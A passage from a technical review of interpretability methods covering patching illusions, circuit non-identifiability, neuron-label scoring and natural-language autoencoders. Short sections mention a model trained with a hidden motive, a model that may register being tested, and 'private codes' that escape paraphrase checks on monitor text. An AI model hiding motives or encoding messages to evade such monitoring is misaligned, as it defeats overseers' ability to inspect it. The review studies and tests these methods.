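The unstable latents together occupied a region of activation space that was similar from run to run, so they were not simply noise, but the SAEs divided that region up differently each time. The same thing happened in an artificial example where 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the shared region has an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. A random region of that size would contain about 60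 per cent of the variance of any set of directions, so overlap between runs has to be well above that to be good evidence that the region is shared.

Reproducible latents are not necessarily correct. On GPT-2, 81 per cent of a ReLU SAE's latents were stable, compared with 52 per cent for TopK, but the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89). TopK and BatchTopK were almost identical in both stability and variance explained, even though TopK had recovered nearly five times as many features as BatchTopK in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Every run could also merge the same two features if they always occur together, because merging them lowers the loss.

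Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the stable latents matter to GPT-2 by removing some latents from the rebuilt activations and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than made up for the unstable ones being active less often, yet removing the stable ones worsened predictions far more. But stable latents also reach higher activations, so this result needs the same control that an ablation in Evo 2 would need, which is removing other directions that carry as much variance.

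## Can interventions settle which mechanism a model uses?

The strongest evidence that a model uses the information in its activations has come from experiments that change the activations and measure the output. Such an intervention can refute the claim that a model uses certain information, but claims about how the model uses it are harder to test. Several mechanisms can respond identically to the same intervention, and an intervention can also trigger behavior that plays no part in how the model normally works.

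### What ablation and patching can show

An experimenter who ablates a component or direction has to replace its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the average activation over many inputs, and resampling ablation uses the activation from another input chosen at random. The choice matters because zero may lie far outside the activation's normal range and harm the output for that reason alone.

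Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on that sentence and stores one component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to help it recall where landmarks are.

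A patching experiment can show different things depending on which run the activations are copied from. Suppose that components A and B both represent the value of an input X, which is 1 in the ordinary run and 0 in an altered run, and that the researcher patches only A.

| How the model computes its output | Copying A = 0 into the ordinary run | Copying A = 1 into the altered run |
|---|---|---|
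| A or B | Output stays at 1, so A is not necessary. | Output changes to 1, so A is sufficient. |
| A and B | Output changes to 0, so A is necessary. | Output stays at 0, so A is not sufficient. |

A researcher who copies in only one direction will therefore miss both components in one of these two models. A is also "sufficient" only in the narrow sense that copying it changes the answer when everything else in the altered run stays as it was. A could not produce the answer without the parts that use its output.

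### Two routes to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the "or" model to show how several incompatible explanations can pass a standard test. Each explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces a behaviour. A circuit passes the usual faithfulness test if the output stays the same when researchers ablate everything else in the network, here by setting it to 0.

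The circuit {A} passes, because with B at 0 the output equals A, which equals X. The circuit {B} passes for the same reason, and {A, B} passes because it leaves nothing to ablate. Only the empty circuit fails, since it outputs 0 even when X is 1. Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A, B}, which is the right answer. It also ranks {A} and {B} equally, as must any rule that treats A and B alike, because swapping them leaves the model unchanged.

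Setting A or B by hand distinguishes the circuit {A} from the circuit {B}. If the model uses {A}, changing B should have no effect, and if it uses {B}, changing A should have no effect.

| Experiment | Model's output | Predicted by {A} | Predicted by {B} | Predicted by {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
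| X = 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each single-component circuit gets two of the four experiments wrong, and {A, B} gets them all right. With the extra queries, {A, B} is the only explanation with the lowest risk in the interpretability task. This worked because the experimenter knew which components to set. *The Dead Salmons* concedes that finding the right interventions is an open problem in a large network, where spare pathways may operate only in some contexts.

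The tie also depends on ablating to 0, the one value that an "or" ignores. Suppose the researcher instead resamples B from a random input, with X equally likely to be 0 or 1. The circuit {A} then gives the wrong output whenever X is 0 and the resampled B is 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Resampling would have rejected both {A} and {B} without any new kind of query. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the ablation method.

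### When ablation changes nothing

In the "or" model both routes are always active, but language models can also have backup routes that become active only after damage. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023. According to Makelov and colleagues, when a researcher ablates an earlier component, later components that are ordinarily dormant take over, so the experiment fails to show that the ablated component matters.

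In a variant of the example, B copies X only when A is 0. When X is 1, A is 1, B is 0 and the output is 1, so A alone produces the output. If a researcher ablates A, B becomes 1 and the output is still 1. This refutes the claim that the model needs A, but not the claim that it normally uses A. To test normal use, the researcher can ablate A while holding B at 0, its value in the original run. The output then falls to 0. This test requires either knowing about B or holding all the later components that might compensate at their original values.

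Similar caution applies to latent reasoning models, which carry out intermediate steps in activations instead of written words. Researchers have proposed explanations of how these "latent thoughts" lead to answers. *The Dead Salmons* cites *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), by Aswal and colleagues, among studies that found the thoughts are often not causally responsible for the answers. This is strong evidence against inferring a mechanism from a visible pattern. To rule out any role for the thoughts, an experimenter would also have to exclude a backup route to the answer.

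### Turning a written hypothesis into a test

An interchange intervention is activation patching used to test a prediction, though some researchers use the name for patching in general. The researcher writes down an algorithm, proposes which part of the network holds each of its intermediate values, and makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. For pear, pear, fig, plum, the answer is no because only the first pair matches. A candidate algorithm first works out whether the first pair matches. To test it, the researcher takes the activation that supposedly holds this value from a run in which the first pair did not match, and copies it into the run on pear, pear, fig, plum. With the same change, the algorithm treats neither pair as matching and answers yes,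 so the network should also switch to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

This is a riskier prediction than a general fall in accuracy because it specifies the new answer. But researchers have to think of the algorithm before they can test it. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a post from Stanford's AI laboratory, acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong candidates may miss causal structure that is there.

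Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns a hypothesis into a list of activations that a researcher should be able to swap without affecting the model's behaviour. The researcher then makes the swaps and checks whether the behaviour changes. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the hypotheses as covering what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it.

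One of Redwood's applications was a small model that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Take the hypothesis that one attention head checks only whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, that another checks only whether closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones from left to right, and that nothing else matters. The test on the balanced sequence "(())" would run like this:

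1. Replace the first head's activation with its activation on another sequence that has equal numbers, such as "))((".
2. Replace the second head's activation with its activation on another sequence in which closing brackets never get ahead, such as "(()".
3. Replace the activations of all the components that the hypothesis leaves out with activations from random sequences.
4. Run the model on the result and record its loss, which measures how bad its predictions are.

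Both "))((" and "(()" are unbalanced, yet the hypothesis predicts that the model will still answer "balanced". If the first head instead detects whether the whole sequence is balanced, the swap should make the model answer wrongly.

Researchers often report the result as the percentage of loss recovered. If the loss is normally 0.10, rises to 0.70 when the model's answers are unrelated to the input, and is 0.22 after the swaps, the percentage is (0.70 − 0.22)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 80 per cent. This does not mean that the hypothesis explains 80 per cent of the mechanism. *interpretability science*, an online essay, notes that the figure is not very meaningful as a fraction, though hypotheses closer to 100 per cent make predictions more consistent with the model. An average can also hide errors, because a swap may raise the loss on some inputs and lower it on others, and these changes can cancel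 out.

Vague hypotheses have an advantage in this test. For example, the hypothesis that the output depends on everything about the input allows no swaps, so it recovers 100 per cent of the loss. A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps and so has more ways to fail, which makes it more falsifiable in Popper's sense. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses that are about equally specific. Failing the test also doesn't conclusively refute a hypothesis, because the swaps combine activations that may never occur together in a normal run, and that alone may make the model break down.

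### Opening a route the model does not use

Researchers often want to patch a single direction v instead of a whole component. To copy the value along v from one run into another, they measure the activation's strength along v in both runs and add the difference, multiplied by v, to the receiving activation. Makelov and colleagues found that this can change the output exactly as expected even when the model does not normally use v.

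The toy network turns a number x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 times the second unit plus the third, so the output is always x. The first unit is disconnected because its value does not affect the output. The second is dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output. The third passes x to the output.

We can now patch the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden units are (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second, so their strengths along v differ by 4 × 0.71 = 2.83. Adding 2.83 × v to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced x itself. The patch has this effect because v combines the first unit, which differs between the runs, with the second, which affects the output. Patching either unit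 alone would have changed nothing.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a book to", which the model completes with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced a signal about the repeated name's position. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to switch this signal in two places. One was an MLP layer (a part of the network that processes each word's position separately), which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. The other was the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

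| What the patch replaced | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

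The preference is the difference between the two names' scores, and a fall of more than 100 per cent means the model now prefers the wrong name. On average, the model favours the right name by about 33 to 1. A 46.7 per cent fall in the preference would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one direction in one layer.

The rest of the table shows that the effect came from the wrong source. A matrix maps the MLP layer's 3,072 hidden units to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation cannot affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared, even though that part has no effect by itself. Patching the whole layer, which copies any information it holds about the names' positions, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual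 stream passed both checks. The group could find a direction with a stronger effect than the original even after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones.

The illusion also makes a successful edit poor evidence of where a model stores a fact. In GPT2-XL, the group found directions in MLP layers that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole layer. They also showed that ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by editing one weight matrix, is approximately equivalent to an intervention on a single direction. This would explain an earlier finding that such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

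In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy network supports part of the objection. Along v, the hidden activation has strength 0.71x and the output weights have strength 1.41, so this direction contributes 0.71x × 1.41 = x, the entire output. The contributions of the other directions cancel. Someone who rotated the axes could call v the true carrier and the third unit part of an illusion, and the network's behaviour would not contradict them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this about the toy network, but reply that in a real model the same rotation would have to mix activations from different components,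 such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

For GPT-2, a defender of the MLP direction could similarly say that the layer contains two signals about position that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because they think nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair. They seem right about what the model normally uses. The dispute matters much less if the purpose is only to control the output, because the patch does change the model's preference.

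### How many explanations can pass?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how often incompatible explanations fit equally well, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right output. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

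They also first chose two different algorithms for XOR, then searched for groups of units that matched the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So even the test that separated {A}, {B} and {A, B} could not identify a single algorithm here.

These totals are partly due to XOR being a simple task. Two binary inputs have only four combinations and 16 possible functions, so a circuit only has to classify four cases correctly. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that has no effect. But as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly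 one interpretation of a circuit.

Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This gives some hope for models that must perform many tasks with the same units. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. They also compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. Rival circuits, however, can make different predictions. In the "or" model, {A} and {B} agree on ordinary inputs but disagree when someone sets A or B by hand, so an experiment can eliminate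 both. Researchers should treat rival explanations as indistinguishable only after failing to find an intervention on which they differ.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Interchange interventions require a rule for finding an algorithm's values in a network's activations. The simplest rule assigns each value its own neurons. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation of the activation space so that a value can lie along any set of directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens if the rule can be any reversible map.

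If the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's values can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task provably fits any network that solves it, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output. Informally, the map can work as a lookup table. Since each activation identifies its input, the map can assign it the value that the algorithm would compute for that input. After a swap, the reverse map can return an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer. Perfect accuracy would then reflect the map, regardless of what the network computes.

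The theorem assumes that the network already solves the task, so it does not cover untrained networks. In experiments, a flexible map reached more than 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on an untrained network for the task with two pairs of items. It reached 100 per cent on untrained Pythia language models for sentences like the one about Mary and John. It also fitted the algorithm to fully trained models too small to have learned the task, though less accurately.

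Flexible maps also removed a difference between layers that researchers might have taken as a discovery. With rotations, accuracy on the pairs task fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network holds the intermediate values in earlier layers. With the flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will find a map. For a third algorithm on the same task, which copies the first item, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small.

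One reply is to allow only rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of rotations rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope. But this limit is justified only if the model stores the relevant values along straight directions, and whether it does is often part of what the researcher wants to find out. Rotations were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself on the task, which suggests that even rotations can learn part of the task.

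Testing on new data is a more promising reply. The flexible map did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, because it had learned particular names rather than a general variable for sentence structure. Untrained copies of the network give a second check, as they do for probes.

Makelov and colleagues exposed the illusion in GPT-2 by patching the whole layer and removing the disconnected part of the direction. A simple map and new data would not have been enough, since they used a single straight direction, the simplest kind of map, and tested it on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. A researcher who claims that a model uses a trained direction therefore needs these checks as well as a test on new data. The same holds for causal editing with sparse autoencoders, where a clean edit shows control over an output but may work through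 a route that the model does not normally use.

### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote down what an ideal circuit should do and tested six published ones. Two were synthetic, in models compiled from known programs. The others were circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models:

- *Induction* continues a repeated pattern, so that after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" the model predicts "ley".
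- *Docstring* predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- *Indirect object* completes sentences like the one about Mary and John.
- *Greater-than* completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on a random input. The independence test checks whether removing the circuit leaves a network whose scores are unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each connection in the circuit with that of removing connections added at random.

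| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A failure is more informative than a pass, because a circuit passes whenever the data provide no significant evidence against it, which is more likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. The equivalence test also considers only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each input, so a circuit could differ from the model by a large amount on every input and still pass if it scored too high about as often as too low.

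None of the discovered circuits is arbitrary, though. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the full model, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30 per cent. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. The tests therefore refuted the claim that these circuits contain exactly what the model uses, but not the claim that they matter to their tasks.

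For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, patching the circuit with activations from an altered input changed the output more than patching the entire model in the same way. This did not happen with zero ablation. The size of the change therefore depended on the replacement activations as well as on the circuit, which is a concern for anyone who judges a circuit by the damage its removal does.

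A discovered circuit may also change if the researcher repeats the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 Small on many inputs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was typically about half its average. When they used edge attribution patching, an approximation researchers use because exact patching is too slow, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

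The group then used a refinement of the fast method to search for circuits on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, which for two circuits of 20 connections would mean sharing about 14. They tentatively propose a minimum average of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, or about 18 shared connections out of 20.

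Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one setting produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced one of 17. Their reported overlap of 0.098 means they shared only four connections. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so faithfulness is no basis for choosing between them. The overlaps for the indirect-object task were equally small, but they are weaker evidence because those circuits were poor explanations, disagreeing with the model on at least 69 per cent of inputs.

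Méloux and colleagues note that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. Some of the variation could come from small samples or from the approximation, and better methods might reduce it. Noise and non-identifiability can also combine, as in the "or" model. If A and B are equally good, a little noise in their scores will determine which one a search selects, and the selection will change from sample to sample.

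Claims about single units can be easier to test than claims about circuits, because the researcher can specify which inputs should excite the unit. *A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* (2026) applied three criteria, completeness, falsifiability and relevance, to units that respond to particular colours. The tests combined ablation with artificial images, natural images and changes to the input. Five units in three image classifiers met all three criteria, including both units excited by colours and units inhibited by them. The ablations tested whether a neuron's preferences matter to the network, a check that Leavitt and Morcos had found missing. Because the five units were chosen, the results show that such an explanation is possible but don't indicate what share of a network's units could be explained this way.

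## Can a written description of an activation be refuted?

Researchers often describe a neuron or dictionary entry with a short label, such as "fires on legal terms". Almost anyone shown this label next to three sentences about lawsuits would accept it. Read strictly, the label implies three predictions: the unit is active on legal terms, it is inactive on everything else, and changing its activation changes how the model handles legal text.

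*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) turned the first two predictions into measurements. It treats a label as the set of all strings that fit it. Precision is the share of those strings that activate the unit, and recall is the share of activating strings that fit the label. Low precision means the label is too broad, and low recall means it leaves out much of what the unit responds to.

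Vague wording can make these measurements impossible. More than 30 per cent of the labels in the collection that Huang and colleagues studied contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether a unit labelled "mentions of pizza and related food items" should respond to "mozzarella". Testers therefore need to list the strings that fit a label before they look at the activations.

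### How a wrong label gets a high score

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a label. It then used the label to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some test passages, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. According to Huang and colleagues, there were ten test passages, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random.

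Such a test can miss most of a label's errors. Take an invented unit that responds to the words "court" and "appeal" in any sense, including tennis courts and appeals for calm. Its strongest activations all come from legal sentences, so GPT-4 labels it "legal terms". In a corpus of 10,000 sentences, the counts are:

| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence has a legal term | 100 | 300 | 400 |
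| Sentence has no legal term | 100 | 9,500 | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The label's precision is 25 per cent (100/400) and its recall is 50 per cent (100/200). But it is right about all five top sentences, and it is wrong about only 400 of the 10,000 sentences from which the random five are drawn, so the chance that it is right about all ten is 0.96⁵, or 82 per cent. Testing on the whole corpus would not help if the score were the share of correct predictions, because the label would score 96 per cent and predicting that the unit is never active would score 98.

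### Patterns among the strongest activations

People also find patterns in top examples too easily. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT and read the ten from each source that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one Wikipedia collection began with the dates of historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone who had used only one source would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

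Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held top-activating or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-activating sets for neurons, 82 per cent of the top-activating sets for random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. A pattern among a neuron's top-activating sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special, because random directions show patterns about as often. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources, but that average may be based on very few neurons, since the published counts add up to only 25 sets.

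Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to geometry. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the ten that lie farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the extreme change with the dataset. The researchers found some directions that seem to keep their meaning across datasets, and they recommend testing every label on several datasets.

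### Checking OpenAI's best labels

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each label, and they searched a large corpus for other strings that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence but did respond to a sentence about Philadelphia.

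These figures refute the strict reading of the labels, but Bills and colleagues had claimed only that a score above 0.8 meant the label accounted for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. Huang and colleagues instead counted any activation above zero. The labels also did far better than labels borrowed from other neurons, which scored zero on a combined measure of precision and recall.

The third prediction did worse. If a neuron carries the year, copying its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. Huang and colleagues made swaps like this on groups of neurons, chosen by how well a relevant label had scored. On most tasks, swapping these neurons changed the answer about as often as swapping randomly chosen ones. Swapping neurons whose activations tracked the concept changed it much more often, so there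 were neurons that affected the answer, but choosing by label score had missed them.

### What newer scores changed

Later pipelines show the labelling model a wider range of examples. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses 40 passages, four from each tenth of the activation range. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses ten activating passages and ten random ones. The wider range would have helped with the invented unit, because the tennis courts would probably have appeared among the weaker activations.

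The scoring changed too. In detection, a model reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test in which the model predicts how strongly each of 50 documents activates the latent, including documents that don't activate it at all.

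Fuzzing also has a flaw, because the number of marked tokens can reveal whether a passage is activating. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored runs on the website Neuronpedia and found that the program that built the tests marked about 1.9 tokens in an activating passage and 3.6 in a non-activating one. A rule that counts marks and ignores the label reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the label reached 0.838. That rule needs to know in advance how many marks the non-activating passages carry, but a second rule that doesn't need this information also outscored the language models, by 0.902 to 0.844, in a preregistered test on 500 new latents.

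Chen does not show that the language models exploited the marks, and removing the clue barely changed one model's scores. But a score of 0.84 means little if a rule that ignores the label can get 0.90. Chen proposes that researchers report the best such rule's score beside every score, along with the score when labels are shuffled among latents. On passages without the clues, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. That gap is good evidence that the labels carry information, even though 0.331 looks low by itself.

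### Turning an activation into text and back

A label describes one unit. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a text z. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate of the activation, R(z). Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average of

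‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. They therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

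The texts produced by natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have led to discoveries that other evidence supports. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's texts kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user well before the switch. Researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another test, an automated auditor had to identify a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one.

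The team also used edited texts to steer the model. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme, the NLA's text suggested that the line would end in "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house". This result is weaker evidence for the original text than it seems, because a reconstructor that has learned which direction promotes "mouse" could produce it even if Claude had never planned to write "rabbit".

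Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a similar objection to the claim that NLAs reveal when Claude believes it is being tested. The NLA's texts mention testing more often on real tests, and less often after someone makes the prompts more realistic. The same pattern would appear if Claude had no belief about being tested and its internal state only tracked how artificial a prompt looks.

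The texts also contain many false statements about the input. One text for a passage on Korean history included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for checking individual claims. Anthropic advises users to read the texts for themes and to confirm what they find with other methods.

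### Asking a model about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on questions with known answers. They report that the oracles also work on kinds of questions they weren't trained on, and match or beat earlier methods at auditing models.

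An oracle can use the wording of a question to guess the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, simple rewording of a question shifted scores by up to 10 per cent, and one oracle fabricated a confident but irrelevant reason for an answer about electronic locks. The input text can also reveal the answer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on a common set of tasks, a model given only the input text did at least as well as methods that read activations. Success on those tasks therefore does not show that a method has learned anything about the model being studied.

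### Good reconstruction, false claims

Suppose a verbaliser always writes "market" when a story is set in a forest and "forest" when it is set in a market, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. Reconstruction is perfect, yet every statement about the setting is false. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can detect this kind of consistent relabelling.

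Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for such failures in practice. The first test used a public NLA for the model Qwen-2.5-7B, whose texts scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Dingeto had a language model replace one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. This lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1 per cent of 1,517 claims. An earlier editing model had often rewritten the surrounding words too, which inflated the apparent effect about sevenfold.

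Other changes to the whole text showed what the reconstructor relied on:

| Change to the text | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide function words such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

The score depends mostly on the text's general meaning, and single facts hardly affect it. The score gives no reason to believe the claims outside the 2.1 per cent, though they may still be true. The 2.1 per cent is also a lower bound, because when an activation was known to contain a topic, the method recovered it only 28 per cent of the time. Dingeto attributes the problem mostly to the activation, from which linear probes recovered few specific facts.

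The second test used small models trained on invented stories, so that Dingeto knew every fact. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. In the NLA's text, Mia was at a market with a mirror and would go on to paint, yet the text scored 0.94. Changing the correct name hardly affected the score, but changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. The reconstructor was relying on false words, including one about an event that came after the activation in the story. Dingeto calls these words private codes and found them in all five standard training runs.

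A paraphrase that kept the meaning of "market" would also keep this code, so the paraphrase tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to look for hidden messages could miss it. Dingeto exposed the codes by switching to a reconstructor that had never seen the verbaliser's texts. For the kinds of detail that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the score fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

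### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the model under study. During training, small linear predictors read chosen content from one layer, such as whether certain words occurred recently. The model learns to minimise

language-modelling loss + w × the predictors' loss

where w sets how much readability counts. Afterwards, new probes check whether the content is readable, in case the original predictors and the model have developed a code of their own.

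On the invented stories, newly trained NLAs then described the chosen content almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared. The result was weaker in Pythia-160M, which was trained on ordinary text. With RECAP, new probes detected whether each of 64 chosen words was present with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without it, and the model's predictions did not clearly worsen. But only 44 per cent of the words in the NLA's descriptions were actually present, up from 6 per cent without RECAP, and many of the false words still affected reconstruction.

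The probes were more reliable than the text. Dingeto replaced true words in the NLA's texts with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, and the probes still separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.95. Without RECAP, the probes performed at chance.

This protection covers only the chosen content, and most of it disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. It also concerns what the model stores rather than what it uses, since changing the activation barely affected the model's behaviour. RECAP therefore supports claims of readability for models whose developers adopt it, but it cannot check descriptions of existing models.

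### Telling a true description from a plausible one

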